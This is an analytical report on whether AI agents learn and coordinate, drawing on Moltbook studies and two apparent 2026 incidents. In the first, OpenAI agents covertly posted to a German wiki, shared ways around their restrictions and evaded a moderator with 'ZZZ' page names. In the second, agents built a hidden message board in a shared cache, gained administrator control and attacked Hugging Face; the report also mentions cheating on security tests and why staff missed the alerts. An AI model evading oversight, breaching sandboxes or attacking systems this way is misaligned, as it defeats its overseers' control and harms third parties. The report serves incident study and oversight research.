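Li argues that these signals reflect different kinds of human influence, since a person can schedule advertisements or prompt a philosophical post on a whim. That may be true, but it leaves the timing method without outside support, and Li accepts that the validation rests mainly on the shutdown. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks, with a lot of help from AI tools, and warns that it may contain errors. The 54.8% is best treated as the share of agents with uneven posting times, not the share with a person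 behind them.

### Six viral stories and four busy accounts

Li also searched for the first post on each of six themes that had made Moltbook famous, and compared how common each theme was before the shutdown and after it:

| Theme | Timing of the first poster | Fall in share of posts | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
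| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

None of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent, but only four of the first posters had a usable score. Since only 15.3% of classified agents counted as autonomous, four agents picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51), so this result is not surprising.

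The declines are hard to interpret because every theme became less common, including the one that Li doesn't attribute to people. Promotional posts grew from 20.1% to 28.0% of the total, which would shrink the share of everything else even if nobody had stopped posting about religion. Interest may also have faded. Li thinks the founding post of Crustafarianism, which announced that "63 Prophet seats remain", reads like a human joke, but language models write such jokes too.

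The best-explained theme is "my human", the agents' phrase for their owners. Moltbook's instruction file suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". Thousands of agents received this sentence, and many then used its wording. An analyst who saw only the posts might have reported that a new phrase was spreading from agent to agent.

Li's evidence of coordination is much stronger for four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, which wrote 131,399 comments. Nearly all the comments with readable dates were posted on 5 February. At least two of the four accounts commented on each of 877 posts, typically 12 seconds apart. Independent agents would be unlikely to keep that up, so the accounts probably shared a script. Li suspects a single operator, but also reports that the comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which complicates that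 explanation. Several people running copies of the same program would fit the evidence about as well.

The four accounts wrote 32% of the comments Li had gathered at that stage. Their share of all comments on the site could differ, because Li's final collection held 11.6% of the 3.86 million comments posted during the study. Whatever the true share, a script can flood a forum without learning anything.

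### Six changes to the instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues avoided having to guess who was behind each agent. They asked what happened when Moltbook changed the instructions that all its agents receive. At each visit an agent downloads a checklist from the site and works through it. Two other files describe what agents can do and what limits apply. The researchers found 41 saved copies of these files in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and identified six changes. They then compared the week before each change with the week after, using 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments:

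| Date (2026) | Change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit on comments | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Heartbeat cut from 4 hours to 30 minutes | Posts with any comment fell from 90% to 32% |
| 8 February | Limits on new agents' first day | First-day actions per agent fell by 88% |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts there fell by 83% |
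| 25 February | Puzzle before a post appears; looser rules on following | Posts per day rose by 160% |
| About 1 March | New checklist | Posts per day fell by 48% |

For the last change they had only four days of data afterwards.

The researchers conclude that hard limits work immediately, but advice has no effect until it becomes a step in the checklist. The files had long included advice to upvote good contributions, but agents rarely did. After the March checklist included upvoting as a step, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

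Most of these comparisons have no control group, since every agent received the new file, and some of the effects are less clear than they look. After the cryptocurrency ban, for example, cryptocurrency posts fell from 24,055 a day to 4,167, but their share of the main community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so other posts there must have fallen sharply too. If the share hadn't changed, cryptocurrency posts would still have dropped by about 80%, so very little of the 83% drop in that first week can be credited to the ban.

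The 88% fall among new agents may partly reflect a change in who was joining. In *MoltNet* (2026), Feng, Huang and colleagues counted 356,389 posts on 9 February alone, the day after the limits came in, that were only machine-readable commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens. (That is more posts than Li's whole collection holds, although Li describes it as complete to 10 February.) New accounts that only created tokens would lower the average number of comments per newcomer with or without a rule. Newcomers' posts hardly changed, falling from an average of 3.78 to 3.57 on the first day, which is still above the supposed limit of three.

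The March checklist is a more direct test of the researchers' rule. It made replying to activity on an agent's own posts the first priority, yet post authors took part in 12.7% of threads afterwards, compared with 13.1% before. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that the effect needs more time. But an agent that follows its checklist should change at its next visit, so the rule has at least one exception. The evidence still supports the weaker conclusion that instructions in a text file often cause large swings in activity on Moltbook, and that these swings needn't involve learning.

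### What stayed the same

Some habits did not change after any of the six dates. Agents described themselves in much the same words, flattered one another, used the same vocabulary in every community and rarely returned to threads they had started. Zerhoudi and colleagues call these habits model-driven, and they call the habits that changed with the files instruction-driven.

If agents learned the habit on the platform, newcomers would lack it at first and pick it up after some exposure, and agents in a philosophy community would come to differ from agents in a chess community. Instead, the habit was uniform across 5,400 communities and steady for 40 days, which suggests that the agents brought it with them. The main thing thousands of separately owned agents share on arrival is the training of their language models, so they probably learned the habit there. Comparing agents' first posts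 with their later ones would test this more directly.

Agents also arrive with their owners' settings, which persist just as well as a model does. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues shows how much those settings matter. They compared a control agent with twelve others, changing either the personality file, the model, or the rules and memory:

| What differed | Average words per post or comment |
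|---|---|
| Personality file | 9 to 261 |
| Model | 92 to 216 |
| Rules and memory | 66 to 93 |

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since there was only one agent per setting and one week of data. The largest difference is not, because the researchers had told the nine-word agent to speak rarely. An outsider who watched that agent for a month would have seen a very stable habit and might have attributed it to the model rather than to the file containing that instruction.

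Persistence is therefore good evidence that the habits weren't learned on the platform, but weak evidence that the model in particular caused them. One of the four, authors' absence from their own threads, may even belong in the other group. Zerhoudi and colleagues list it as model-driven, but they also note, as an explanation, that the checklist had no step for replies before March.

### Did upvotes change anything?

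Feng and colleagues concluded from one month of data on 148,000 agents that agents, like people, post more after a social reward. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. The share was about 60% among agents with the most karma, the site's running score of approval, and about 35% among those in the middle of the ranking.

Feng and colleagues measure the share of an agent's posts that come after its biggest success. This can't show whether the agent posts more actively after a reward, because it ignores how fast the posts came. An agent that posts once a day for ten days and has its biggest success on day 3 makes seven of its ten posts afterwards, a share of 70%. Feng and colleagues would count it as posting more actively after the reward, although its pace never changed.

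Even the difference between popular and less popular agents could be arithmetic. If an agent has n posts and the top one falls at a random position, the expected share is

(n − 1) / (2n)

That gives 33% for an agent with three posts and 49% for one with fifty, so agents with few posts automatically have low shares. A share of 60% requires top posts to come early. This would be expected if early posts had less competition, and a post made before 5 February was almost three times as likely to get a comment as a later one. The obvious null model would shuffle the votes among each agent's posts and recalculate the share, but Feng and colleagues don't report one.

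Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents changed what they wrote about in response to votes or to posts they commented on. They divided each agent's posts into batches of ten and checked whether the next batch moved closer in meaning to the posts with the most votes and away from those with the fewest. These shifts centred on zero and almost exactly matched those calculated with shuffled votes. They also compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The agent's writing moved no closer to that post than to a random post from the same day.

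This is better evidence than MoltNet's, though the test could have missed a modest effect. More than half of all posts on Moltbook got no upvotes, so the "best" and "worst" posts in a batch may often have had the same score. There is also reason to expect no effect, because if an agent's checklist doesn't tell it to look at reactions to its posts, the votes may never enter its context window for it to learn from.

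Feng and colleagues also found that 71% of agents wrote less like their stated personas after their top post. But similarity to the persona was already declining with time, from 0.509 on an agent's first day to 0.476 by its seventh. Token commands, which don't resemble any agent's persona, made up 57% of all posts in the dataset. An owner who set an agent to creating tokens in February would have produced the same decline.

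### Shared phrases and failed teamwork

Analysts can also look for learning in the spread of words and methods between agents. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, searched an archive of 90,704 Moltbook agents for phrases of two to five words that more than one agent had used. They found 10,323 such phrases and treated each as a cascade, with the earliest post as its source. In their fitted model, an agent's chance of using a phrase rises from 0.8% with no exposure to 8.8% after ten exposures, then levels off.

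Agents that run on similar models and read the same instruction file would be expected to share phrases even without the contagion this pattern suggests. The phrase "my human", for example, would count as a cascade. The archive doesn't record which model each agent used, so Yee and Koh couldn't compare agents on the same model with and without exposure. Their second analysis found the opposite pattern, in which each further exposure was associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption. They interpret both results as saturation, but the two are hard to reconcile for the first few exposures.

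Only six of the cascades involved behaviour rather than wording or skills. Yee and Koh admit that their method may miss changes that don't come with a fixed phrase, so six is at best a lower limit.

They also looked for teamwork. Out of 60,045 technical threads, 164 had at least three agents, five comments and half an hour of discussion. The researchers scored each thread for working code, tests and useful comments. The group threads scored 0.88 standard deviations lower than single-agent threads of similar length in the same communities, and only 11 met the threshold for success. Yee and Koh point out that groups may have formed around harder problems, so the lower scores don't prove that working together made the results worse. Still, the archive contains no good evidence of agents learning to collaborate.

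Most exchanges on Moltbook were too short for much learning of that kind. In 85.6% of the threads that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied, no comment received a reply. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) describes the site's early activity as closer to parallel reactions than to sustained conversation.

### Adaptation that holds up

Agents react to the posts they read. Some complained when token commands flooded the site, and Feng and colleagues counted 305 complaints among 886 posts discussing the flood. Hostile comments made up 13.7% of those under hostile posts, compared with 3.6% elsewhere, although some topics may attract hostility in posts and comments alike. But these are reactions to text in the context window. To show learning, the same agents' behaviour would have to stay changed after the flood had left their feeds.

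The evidence doesn't support the claims that agents learned from upvotes or that their writing converged through contact. The religion and the secret language remain unexplained. People may well have started them, but Li's timing data can't establish that.

Lasting change in individual agents is more credible, because OpenClaw agents keep memory files from one session to the next, and those with permission can also rewrite their own personality files. Wilson and colleagues cite documented cases in which agents' personalities drifted and the agents turned hostile after such edits, so they denied their own agents this permission. An edit prompted by something the agent had read on Moltbook would count as learning on Moltbook. A few such agents would barely change an average over 90,000. Their owners could find the change by comparing dated copies of the file, but outsiders can see only the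 posts.

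## The German-language wiki: reading coordination from public edit logs

A wiki is a website that its visitors can edit. It can give outsiders a better record than Moltbook did because it may keep dated copies of edits even after someone deletes the page. In late August 2026, researchers searching the internet for unauthorised AI activity found thousands of edits on DSE Wiki, a 25-year-old German-language site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

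*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by agents that called themselves OpenAI's. Roughly 17,000 were on DSE Wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents had to answer timed sets of questions, usually five per set, by looking things up on the web. In one case they had nearly 16 minutes for the opening question, a break of about 43 minutes, and then only about a minute for a follow-up. With so little time, an answer that another agent had already found was very useful. OpenAI had apparently meant the agents to read the internet without writing to it, but they found a way to post. They used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions.

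The agents addressed one another in plain English, so analysts don't have to infer from the timing of edits that they communicated. It is much harder to work out how many agents there were and whether any learned anything that would outlast the wiki.

### From May to July

Most of the dates below come from Von Arx and colleagues. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) is the source for the moderator's discovery, the size of the June surge and the change of topic in July.

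| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents first try to edit a public wiki, on a different site |
| 24 May | First successful edit on DSE Wiki, followed by lists of useful links |
| 2 June | The volunteer moderator notices the pages and starts cleaning up |
| 16 June | Activity jumps and agents start messaging one another openly, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | An agent notices that the moderator is deleting pages in alphabetical order |
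| 21 June | Network addresses linked to OpenAI visit the wiki for the first time |
| 22 June | The edits stop abruptly |
| 1–2 July | A last flurry of edits, on another topic |

The jump on 16 June is a structural break in both the number of edits and their content. It may mean that enough useful pages had accumulated to make the wiki worth reading, which would be a kind of learning by the group. But OpenAI may also have started more agents that day, switched them to a newer model or given them a task with shorter time limits. Analysts can't distinguish between these explanations using the public record, because it contains only what the agents wrote on the wiki. OpenAI holds their instructions and written reasoning.

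### Who ran the agents?

Seetharaman and Satter report in *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that about half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The names are weak evidence of such a link, because a prankster or another company's agent could have used the same ones. Some of the agents also impersonated the site's moderators.

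The network addresses help a little more. Server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do many other companies.

The visits to the wiki are better evidence that OpenAI intervened. Addresses linked to the company first appeared on 21 June. The agents had been active on 26 of the previous 30 days, but their edits stopped on 22 June. On 26 June, 33 such addresses visited. So many people at one company are unlikely to have taken an interest in a nearly abandoned German wiki by coincidence. Von Arx and colleagues think OpenAI probably intervened. The agents' task may simply have ended on 22 June, but this wouldn't explain the visits.

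OpenAI confirmed on 5 September, a day after the investigators published, that the agents were its own. Its statement, reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, refers to the incident "where our agents wrote to several internet sites". OpenAI called this misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developers intended) and said it was similar to cases it had already disclosed.

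Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the statement left out when the company had found out. Seetharaman and Satter's sources said that officials had known for weeks, and OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. The company promised a framework for disclosing such incidents. Forlini (2026) writes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that OpenAI released the first six reports under it later that month.

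An admission about "our agents" doesn't prove that every edit in the data came from one of them. The investigators published only edits they believed agents had made, plus the moderators' deletions, so readers can't use the data to check how well the investigators separated agents from people.

Attribution is even weaker for the other sites volunteers have since found. One volunteer, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, gave the published data to an AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and repeated phrases, which serve as a rough behavioural fingerprint. A volunteer group has traced likely activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds consist of a handful of posts, and the volunteers can't tell which company ran the agents behind them.

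### Why 3,100 labels are not 3,100 agents

Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 3,700 distinct names that the agents gave themselves. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) analyses a dataset of 14,591 edits under 3,103 labels. Murtuza calls these labels "agents", but each is only a name attached to some edits.

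The real number of agents could be well above or well below 3,100. An agent that picks a new name for each of its five questions leaves five labels, while twenty running copies of a model that all call themselves "OpenAIResearcher" leave only one. These errors don't necessarily cancel out. Many messages also end with a signature such as "CohortAgentB", which may not match the name the agent used for the edit.

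Network addresses might have shown which labels belonged together, but the published data contain only five distinct partial addresses, each attached to a single label. OpenAI could presumably match labels to running copies using its own logs.

### A test that could not fail

Murtuza tested whether edits under different labels occurred close together in time on the same page more often than chance would predict. The method counts pairs of edits made to the same page within 24 hours of each other under different labels. A permutation test with 2,000 shuffles of the labels then shows whether that count is unusually high.

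In the first version, the program discarded every pair with matching labels before counting how many pairs had different labels. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs were therefore counted as different. This mistake is easy to make if the same code also draws a network diagram, which needs only links between different labels.

A small invented example shows the damage. Three pages have two edits each:

| Page | Labels on its two edits |
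|---|---|
| 1 | A and A |
| 2 | B and B |
| 3 | A and B |

Only one of the three pairs has different labels. The average across the 20 ways to distribute three As and three Bs among the six edits is 1.8 such pairs. The observed count is lower, so edits with the same label tend, if anything, to fall on the same page.

Suppose an analyst now discards pages 1 and 2 because their labels match. The one remaining pair has different labels, so the coordination score is 100% and no shuffle can beat it, even though the full data pointed away from coordination.

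If only one pair were left, 60% of shuffles would tie with the real labels, so the p-value would still be too high to be significant. A tie is practically impossible with 2.3 million pairs, because if even one shuffled pair in a thousand had matching labels, the count would fall about 2,300 short of the maximum.

So none of the 2,000 shuffles reached the real count. By the formula for sampled shuffles, the p-value is

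p = (0 + 1) / (2,000 + 1) = 1/2,001 ≈ 0.0004998

Murtuza first obtained this same figure, the smallest that 2,000 shuffles can give. With 20,000 shuffles it would have been about 0.00005, and the "finding" would have looked ten times stronger without any new evidence. Murtuza noticed the mistake only because the number of "coordinated" pairs equalled the total number of pairs, "a coincidence too exact to be real".

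Analysts can catch this error before they look at any result. They shuffle the labels once, treat the shuffled data as real, and run the whole analysis on them, including the step that selects the pairs. A sound test should give a p-value below 0.05 in about one in twenty such trials. Murtuza's first version would have given 1/2,001 almost every time.

### Three more errors

Murtuza found three other problems, and each had distorted the counts:

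| Problem | With the error | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Categories and keywords that missed what agents wrote | 33 edits counted as communication | 4,320 |
| Records that didn't match between files | 0 of 5,217 deletions linked to a page's history | 3,969 |
| A few extremely busy pages | 556,513 pairs, 95.2% with different labels | 27,162 pairs, 88.6% with different labels |

The program originally assigned each edit to the category of the first rule that fitted. One of the broadest rules, called "coordination", applied whenever a different label had edited the same page within the previous 24 hours. It fits 62% of edits, and the program assigned most of those to it before checking rarer categories such as re-creating a deleted page. Four categories ended up with no edits. Murtuza now lets an edit belong to several categories. The name "coordination" is still misleading, because two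 agents can edit a page in turn without reading each other's work.

The program also undercounted communication, for a related reason. It searched for words like "message", "send" and "reply", but the agents mostly used other terms. The word "relay" appears in 2,868 of the 14,591 edits, and references to question rounds, such as "R3", appear in 3,058. Searching for the agents' own vocabulary raised the count from 33 to 4,320, or 31.6% of the 13,692 edits in the main analysis.

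Murtuza then checked a sample of 132 of these edits, and all contained at least one of the more reliable terms. This is mildly reassuring, but the program had selected the edits for containing terms from that vocabulary, so the check was almost bound to succeed. A more informative test would have people judge whether each edit was meant for another agent, without seeing how the program had classified it. If they also read some of the edits the program rejected, they could estimate how many messages it still misses.

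The records didn't match because one file listed a page as "--help" and another listed it as "dse/--help", so the program couldn't connect any deletion with the edits to the deleted page. Murtuza had also removed labels with few edits before looking for responses to deletions. This removed many of the agents most likely to matter, since an agent that appears once to restore a page has only one edit. In a test file, the program also dropped a few valid dates without a warning because it parsed them all using a single format.

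Busy pages can dominate the count of pairs, which grows roughly with the square of the number of edits. Ten edits in a day make 45 pairs, while 100 make 4,950. Eight pages, including what was probably the wiki's front page, would have supplied about 95% of the pairs in the main test. Murtuza at first removed these pages from the whole study, which also removed the 2,327 edits to the front page that the agents and the moderator had fought over. The final version leaves out the eight pages only where they would dominate the count.

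Murtuza turned these mistakes into a checklist for other analysts:

- Choose the pairs without looking at the labels.
- Test in both directions and say which way the result points.
- Let one edit count in several categories.
- Calculate each measure on all the data before filtering anything out.
- Look for places so busy that they dominate the totals, and exclude them only where necessary.
- Read a sample by hand before trusting an automatic category.
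- Check that files match by comparing actual values, and specify the date format.
- Look at every column before concluding that something is missing.

The checklist is sensible, but it should also require analysts to state what a label represents, because even a flawless test on labels can lead to wrong conclusions about agents.

### The corrected result points the other way

With the pairs chosen blindly, Murtuza again ran 2,000 shuffles, this time counting extreme results in either direction. The test uses only labels with a minimum number of edits, and Murtuza tried four minimums:

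| Minimum edits per label | Pairs | Share with different labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61,784 | 94.4% |
| 3 | 42,362 | 92.0% |
| 5 (main analysis) | 27,162 | 88.6% |
| 10 | 9,306 | 78.7% |

In all four rows, the share is lower than in the shuffled data, so edits under the same label were closer together than chance predicts. The first version seemed to show the opposite. Every row has a p-value of 0.0009995 (2/2,001), the smallest this two-sided test can give, so the evidence may still be stronger in some rows than in others. The rows also reuse many of the same edits, so they aren't four independent confirmations.

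With hundreds of labels, almost any random pair will have different labels, so a share of 88.6% is not evidence of a lot of contact between them. The main analysis has 606 labels and 6,467 edits. If all the labels had been equally active, shuffling would produce only about 40 matching pairs out of 27,162, but the real data have 3,110. Some labels were busier than others, which raises the number expected by chance, though probably not enough to explain the difference.

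If chance alone gives different labels in about 99.8% of pairs, coordination could raise that figure by only about 0.2 percentage points, so the test could hardly have detected it. Murtuza acknowledges that the test has limited power with so many labels.

Murtuza attributes the matching pairs to agents often saving a page several times in one sitting while building long lists of links, which people also do on ordinary wikis. The result rules out labels being scattered over pages at random, but there was little reason to believe they were.

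Agents could be sending one another messages even when the edit log shows edits under only one label. An agent might save a page of answers six times in an hour, which makes 15 pairs of edits with matching labels. Fifty other agents might then read the page without editing anything. The answers would have reached 50 agents, but the log would show only the first agent's label, because reading doesn't leave an edit.

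Shared names could also hide coordination. If several copies used the name "OpenAIResearcher" to update one page together, the test would count their exchange as repeated edits by a single editor.

The wording of the posts is better evidence than their timing. An analyst could look for an unusual answer or odd mistake that appears under one label and later under another. Agents working on the same question might still arrive at the same answer separately. The moderator's deletions could help test this. If the mistake recurred more often under labels that arrived while the page was up than under those that arrived after its deletion, the agents probably read it there. The analyst would have to compare labels with the same question and allow for backup copies.

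The investigators' account has one example that gives both the timing and the content of the posts. On 20 June an agent posted a technique for getting around a restriction, and 14 minutes later another agent reported that it had worked. The second agent's report may not be true, but it is hard to explain unless that agent had read the first post.

### Did deleting pages work?

Murtuza also compared the number of edits to each page in the seven days before a deletion and the seven days after it. Pages received an average of 0.6 fewer edits afterwards, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰⁷. Murtuza takes this to mean that deletion suppressed activity more often than it provoked an immediate return.

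The comparison is unfair, despite its extraordinarily small p-value, because someone has to write a page before the moderator can delete it. Suppose 100 agents each create a page, save it once and never come back, and the moderator deletes every page two days later. Each page has one edit before the deletion and none after it. The test would show a drop of exactly one edit per page, with a tiny p-value, even though the deletions had no effect on the agents.

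Many of the wiki's pages may have been rather like this. Murtuza's data contain an average of 2.8 edits per page, excluding the front page. Where a page was edited more often, the moderator may have noticed it just after a burst of edits, when activity was likely to fall anyway.

The swarm's departure makes the problem worse. If the moderator deleted a page on 20 June, the agents were present for only about two of the next seven days. The timing of the clean-up suggests that many deletions came that late or later. Lacsina reports in *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* that for five days the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. That would leave a backlog of around 1,500 pages. Any that the moderator deleted just after 22 June would show a drop in edits because the agents had already left.

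Some activity may also have moved elsewhere. When an agent abandoned a page and continued on a backup copy, the original page's count fell, but the swarm was no less active.

The moderator's alphabetical order could make a better test possible, because the date of a deletion depended partly on the page's name and less on how busy the page was. Among pages of the same age and with similar recent activity, an analyst could compare those the moderator had just reached with those slightly later in the alphabet. If deletion discouraged the agents, edits on the same subjects should fall faster in the first group, even after counting new pages under other names. The comparison would have to stop around 19 June, when agents began choosing names that would put their pages last.

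Treating the 3,969 matched deletions as separate experiments also overstates the evidence. One moderator carried them out against one swarm, often on pages for the same task, so anything else that changed that week would affect many of them at once.

### Sixty-two pages that came back

For a while Murtuza's program found no re-creations of deleted pages because it was searching for a type of event that the data don't contain. A column in the data marks 67 events as the first re-creation of a page after a particular deletion. Murtuza could connect 62 of these to specific edits, which appear under 53 labels. In every case the same account had deleted the page, which fits the investigators' description of a single volunteer doing the work by hand.

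These 62 cases are good evidence that the pages' return didn't depend on one persistent agent, unless a few agents were using most of the 53 names. They make up only about 1.6% of the deletions that Murtuza could match. The number of attempts to save material was probably higher, since the column leaves out backups under new names and apparently any later re-creations of the same page.

Re-creating a deleted page doesn't always mean resisting its removal, because the agents often named pages after their task, and a newcomer with the same question could have chosen the same name without knowing that the page had ever existed. Similarly, in the arithmetic experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, agents overwrote one another's numbers because they had all picked names such as "calc". An analyst could compare the new text with the deleted text. A word-for-word copy would suggest that its author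 had seen the old page or a backup of it, while newly written text on the same question would suggest a shared habit of naming.

The message of 19 June is much clearer evidence of a response to the moderator. Its author said that the clean-up seemed to be running alphabetically and told readers to try a page whose name began with "ZZZ" if the current one vanished. That agent had noticed a pattern and planned around it. It is harder to tell whether others learned the trick from this message, because copies of one model might each think of it after watching the same pages disappear. An analyst would want to know whether labels that had edited near the message used "ZZZ" names sooner than labels that hadn't.

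### What the wiki remembered

Wiki pages outlast the sessions of the agents that write them, so the group could become better informed even if no agent remembered anything from one day to the next. Under the broad definition by Lövdén and colleagues, the agents and the wiki together had learned. Information stored in the wiki, rather than in the agents' memory, is also the explanation of the June messages that requires the fewest assumptions.

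It doesn't fully explain how so many separate agents reached the same obscure site. Willison suggests that training may have put knowledge of the wiki into the model's weights. If agents that used the wiki got better scores, and OpenAI was training the model on those scores, later versions would be more likely to look for it. Von Arx and colleagues couldn't tell whether the task was part of training or testing. If it was only a test, the scores wouldn't have changed the weights.

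A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents searched separately for somewhere to write and DSE Wiki came early on the list because models learn from much the same text. The investigators' search gives this some support. They asked Kimi K3, another company's model with no known involvement in the incident, to name old forums and wikis that agents might be able to write to, and the software that DSE Wiki runs on came second among the wikis it listed. But Kimi K3 named the software, which other sites also use, so its answer doesn't explain why most of the activity ended up on one site.

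The agents also tried other wikis, which looks more like searching than recalling a memorised address. The brief return in July fits either explanation, because those agents could have remembered the site through their weights or found it again.

OpenAI could test the two explanations by giving a new lookup task to a version of the model from before 24 May and to one from after the surge, both without saved notes or access to earlier messages. If the later version tried to reach DSE Wiki much more often, some of the learning would be in its weights. If both versions tried equally rarely, that would suggest the learning was stored mainly on the wiki. An outsider can't run this comparison without the old versions, and the agents' edits don't show which version wrote them.

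## The message board inside OpenAI: what full logs and recorded reasoning add

Six days after the last edits to the German-language wiki, agents at OpenAI set up a message board inside the company. This time, outside investigators could read the agents' own records. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but they all installed software from the same cache, and some found they could leave messages in it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

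METR evaluates AI systems and is independent of the companies that build them. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could trace messages to the agents that wrote them and read the reasoning each agent recorded before acting. Nobody studying Moltbook or the wiki from outside could do either.

### Three warnings before the attack

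The first message dates from 12 May, according to the technical report that OpenAI published on the incident. An agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note in the cache asking other agents to upload it. By the next day, other agents had found notes like this and were adding their own. OpenAI then had three chances to recognise what was going on:

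| Date (2026) | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | An alert about an agent scanning the internal network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the cache as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
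| 5 July | The cache had gone down under heavy use, and agents had gained administrator control of it | Responders took it offline and rebuilt it, and security tests resumed on 7 July |

All three were real anomalies, so a better alarm threshold wouldn't have helped. OpenAI doesn't explain the decision of 27 June, but the most likely reason is that the alert seemed to have an innocent cause. Scanning a network is roughly what one would expect from an agent whose task is to break into software.

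Ordinary runs rarely build a message board, so finding one is stronger evidence of trouble than finding a network scan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one run in 100 goes seriously out of bounds. If 60% of those runs scan the network and 30% of ordinary runs do too, a scan raises the probability of trouble from 1% to only 2%. If 30% of the bad runs build a message board and 0.1% of ordinary ones do, a board raises it to 75%. The responders found both, and they seem to have applied their explanation for the scan to the board as well.

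On 5 July the responders treated the problem as a break-in and fixed the flaw that had allowed it. The incident response leaders did not yet know about the board or see why it mattered. The people who had come across it in May and June apparently hadn't passed on enough for anyone to notice that it kept coming back.

OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, though this is easier to see in hindsight. The company lists the alerts that preceded the attack but doesn't say how many similar alerts were not followed by an attack, so it is hard to judge how unusual the June alert looked to the people on call.

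### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems. It uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security alerts, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a correlation between signals revealed the intrusion. This example shows why it helps to require more than one alarm.

The company then used its own AI agents to go through the attacker's logged actions, and produced a timeline in hours instead of days. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) reports about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, grouped into about 6,280 clusters.

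Hugging Face could tell from these records that autonomous agents were responsible, but not which model they ran on. Its disclosure of 16 July describes a single "actor" using a swarm of short-lived machines. Treating some 700 agents as one intruder is sensible for a defender, who has to shut all of them out, but it would be a poor choice for an analyst who wanted to know whether they had learned from one another.

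Much of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that severe ones reach a person within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend alerts had been slower.

For several days neither company knew that it had half of the evidence. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems led its staff to Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored elsewhere. When OpenAI reported the credentials, Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled some of them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised only then that the two incidents were the same. Hugging Face had also come across the name of one of OpenAI's servers. The companies linked the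 incidents through these exact identifiers and did not need a behavioural fingerprint.

### From 20 million entries to 70,000 messages

OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July and saved the part of the cache that held the main board. This part contained about 20 million entries, of which roughly 1.2 million began with "zz". The agents used this prefix because their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put these messages first. With help from an OpenAI researcher, the investigators also looked at a sample of the other 18.8 million entries. Most of the sampled entries related to cheating on security tests, but none looked like deliberate messages.

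The agents cut files into pieces to fit them into the cache, so an entry was not always a whole message. METR matched 1,048,169 entries to 5,855 files, an average of 179 pieces each. An analyst who counted entries would conclude that 87% of the activity on the board was file sharing. If the analyst instead counted each file once, alongside the roughly 63,000 ordinary messages, the share would be about 8.5%.

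The investigators also had to work out what the names on the board referred to. They first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a group project. The transcripts, which record everything an agent did and wrote during its run, showed that it was part of the names of two agents. Both had the same task, and the first passed its notes to the second. After matching nearly all the messages to transcripts, the investigators concluded that a name usually belonged to one agent throughout, so names were much more reliable here than on the wiki.

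On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another. Agents then began signing important messages with cryptographic keys, and by the end of that day 19 of them had posted a key and sent 429 signed messages in total.

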